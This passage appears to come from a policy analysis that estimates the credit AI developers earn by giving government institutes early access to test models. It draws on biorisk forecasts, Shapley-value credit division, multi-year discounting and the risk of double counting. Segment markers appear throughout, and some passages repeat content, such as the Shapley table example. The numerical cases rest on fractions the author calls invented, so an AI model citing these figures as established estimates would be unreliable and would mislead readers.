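So the same institute can have a low q for a model that has just become dangerous and a high q for one far past the danger threshold. This makes it risky to estimate q from past successes, since known flaws tend to be the obvious ones. It also links q to u, because the developer's own tests are also more likely to catch a model far past the threshold.

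As a check, one can also work backwards from the total value of safeguards against biological risk. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 successful general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put that risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept model weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

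Together, those measures lower the annual risk by 85 basis points. If the developers' precautions account for half of that, and a tenth of the precautions' strength comes from the institutes' attacks on them, government testing would lower the risk by about 4 basis points across the whole industry. This is close to the middle case, but the agreement is weak support because both fractions are invented and the middle case describes only one developer.

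*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that raising the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0% would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion. Each basis point is then worth about 140 lives, or $1.2 billion, a year. At that rate, the middle case is worth about $2.8 billion and the low case about $60 million.

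The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger American centre that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run. If the centre tested five developers and each test programme had only the low-case value, the total benefit would be about $300 million. Testing can therefore be a good use of public money even if each developer deserves very little credit for taking part.

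### Dividing the credit

A developer and an institute produce the direct benefit together, so under the counterfactual rule each can claim all of it. In the middle case, each can claim 2.4 basis points, so their claims total 4.8, twice the actual benefit.

The Shapley value divides the benefit among the parties so that their shares add up to the total. Each party's share is the amount it adds to the benefit when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. With one developer and one institute, whichever joins second adds the whole 2.4 basis points. Each joins second in one of the two orders, so each gets 1.2 basis points.

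The counterfactual rule has the opposite problem when developers can replace each other. Suppose testers need access to an unreleased model to learn a new skill, and either developer A or developer B could provide it. The testers, A and B can join in six possible orders.

| Order of joining | Who completes the benefit |
|---|---|
| Institute, A, B | A |
| Institute, B, A | B |
| A, institute, B | Institute |
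| B, institute, A | Institute |
| A, B, institute | Institute |
| B, A, institute | Institute |

Suppose the benefit requires the institute and at least one of two developers. The three can join in six possible orders. The benefit is secured when the institute joins in four of those orders, and when each developer joins in one, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for the institute and 1/6 for each developer. Under the counterfactual rule, each developer gets no credit, because the other developer would have been enough. With five interchangeable developers, each developer's Shapley value falls to 1/30.

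Nuño Sempere defends the Shapley value in *Shapley values* (2019) with the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently. Each would have invented it without the other, so neither gets any counterfactual credit, but the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

He also shows that people who chase counterfactual credit can make bad decisions together. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund one project that does 15 units of good, or each fund a separate project that does 10. The separate projects do more good in total, 20 units, but each donor can claim all 15 units of the joint project, so donors who want the most counterfactual credit will choose the joint one.

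The Shapley value can also mislead, particularly when some decisions are already final. If the first donor has irrevocably paid for half of the joint project, the second should complete it, because that does 15 units of good and her own project would do only 10. But if she counts only a half share of the joint project, 7.5 units, she will wrongly choose her own. Treating the first payment as fixed and dividing credit only among people who still have a choice avoids this error. When only one person still has a choice, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual credit.

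The right rule depends on what the credit is for. A developer deciding whether to share next month's model should use the counterfactual rule if its rivals have already decided, so that it can see whether its engineers' time would do more good elsewhere. By contrast, the Shapley value would give a third interchangeable developer 1/12 of the credit for access that added nothing.

The Shapley value is better for dividing a reward after the event, such as in a public ranking of developers or a prize fund. It also suits companies whose decisions depend on each other. If A and B each see that they would get no counterfactual credit, both may withdraw, and the testers would then learn nothing.

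Some benefits appear only when enough parties take part. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, illustrate this with two farmers moving a rock that neither can lift alone. The first to arrive seems to contribute nothing and the second everything, though both were necessary. An industry custom of testing could work the same way. Suppose it takes hold once three companies join. Each of the three then gets full counterfactual credit, because the custom would have failed without it. If a fourth joins, the counterfactual credit of all four drops to zero, because any three would have been enough, while each company's Shapley share falls only from a third to a quarter.

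Côté and Steuwer, who write about charities, think the Shapley value handles such cases correctly in principle but needs far more information than donors ever have. It needs at least as much information here. An exact calculation requires knowing the benefit that every possible combination of parties would have produced. Three parties have 8 combinations, counting the one in which nobody takes part, but ten have 1,024.

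The result also depends on how one counts the parties. If a test needs a developer, the British institute and the American institute, the developer gets a third of the credit when the institutes count separately and half when they count as one party. Sempere acknowledges a similar problem with a vaccination programme, in which a government may count as one organisation or as ten. Anyone who publishes Shapley shares should therefore list the parties first, because a developer could otherwise raise its share by treating all the public bodies as one.

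Researchers have used similar methods to assign blame. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) divides a group's blame by Shapley value and cites work by Ferey and Dehez on lawsuits in which the damage one person causes depends on what others did before. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies counterfactual and Shapley reasoning to settings in which chance affects the outcome. Such settings are closer to AI testing, where testers can miss a flaw even when the developer shares the model in good faith.

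### Counting several years

The formula covers one year, but an agreement can provide access for many. If an agreement has an 80% chance of continuing from one year to the next, the first year counts in full, the second as 0.8 of a year, the third as 0.64, the fourth as 0.51 and the fifth as 0.41, for a total of about 3.4 years. In the middle case, the expected benefit over five years is then about 8 basis points, compared with 12 if access were certain.

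The five years would be worth 4.5 at a survival rate of 95% and 1.9 at a rate of 50%. Because that difference is only slightly more than twofold, a mistake about political support matters much less than a mistake about f or u.

A developer gets credit only if the agreement survives and stays voluntary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes one step towards compulsory outside scrutiny, Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with its rules. Such an audit differs from a government test of an unreleased model, so the requirement removes only a small part of the credit.

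The experts in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* thought there was a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That is about 14% a year. Restricting one model would make other developers' cooperation less voluntary even without a testing law, as the American interventions of June 2026 arguably did. If there is a further 7% chance each year that a developer or a government ends the access, the combined chance that voluntary access survives each year is 80%.

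The formula also assumes that each year is equally dangerous. If R grew by 25% a year, the growth would exactly cancel the 20% yearly chance of lapse, and five years would be worth five times as much as the first year alone. Growing danger therefore makes a durable agreement much more valuable than a single test. Someone who awards credit at the end of each year for tests already done doesn't need any of these calculations.

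### Adding precedent and expertise

Giving a government institute early access to a model can also encourage rival developers to accept testing and make officials more capable. These benefits belong in the estimate, but they are easy to count twice. The British magazine Prospect gives a well-known example from transport planning. A new railway makes journeys faster, which raises the value of nearby land. A planner can count either the faster journeys or the higher land value, but not both, because the faster journeys are what raised it.

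Separate teams can count the same result more than once without noticing. Joey (2018) recounts in *Triple counting impact in EA* that in the 1990s, different groups at the World Health Organization used their own methods to estimate deaths from different diseases, and some deaths were counted two or three times. If developers, institutes and ministers each publish their own successes, one repaired safeguard could easily be counted more than once too.

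The safest rule is to enter each avoided catastrophe only once, under the heading closest to its cause. With invented numbers and the counterfactual rule, one developer's account for a year might look like this:

- **Direct benefit:** 2.4 basis points, from the middle case.
- **Precedent:** a rival's tests also lower the risk by 2.4 basis points, and there is a 10% chance that the rival would have refused them without the first developer's example. The entry is 0.24.
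- **Expertise:** officials who have learned from the developer's models make better decisions in emergencies, which is worth 0.5.

The total is 3.14 basis points. The precedent entry is small because there is little evidence that developers copied each other. Claiming all of the rival's 2.4 basis points would mean assuming it had no other reason to take part.

Expertise needs the most care to avoid double counting, because better testers also find more flaws. Suppose the developer's cooperation raises q from 0.5 to 0.6, which increases its direct benefit from 2.4 to 2.88 basis points. The extra 0.48 can go under either direct benefit or expertise, and the total is 3.62 either way. Counting it under both would inflate the total to 4.1.

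These entries can be summed within one developer's account, but adding several developers' accounts together would double-count some benefits. The rival will claim its own 2.4 basis points, including the 0.24 that the first developer has already claimed for setting an example. A ranking of the whole industry should instead use Shapley values, which would split the 0.24 equally between the two companies before dividing anything with the institute.

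Each entry also needs its own discount for time. The direct benefit of future tests ends when access ends, while expertise fades gradually. The precedent lasts as long as the rival keeps taking part. Applying the 3.4-year figure to all three would undervalue the precedent if the rival continues after the first developer drops out.

The estimate should also include harms. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the developer's cooperation delays a testing law by a year, and that the law would have lowered the risk by a further 15 basis points. The expected harm is 0.3 basis points, which reduces the total from 3.62 to 3.32. If the chance of delay were 25%, the expected harm would be 3.75 basis points, and the developer's credit for the year would be slightly negative.
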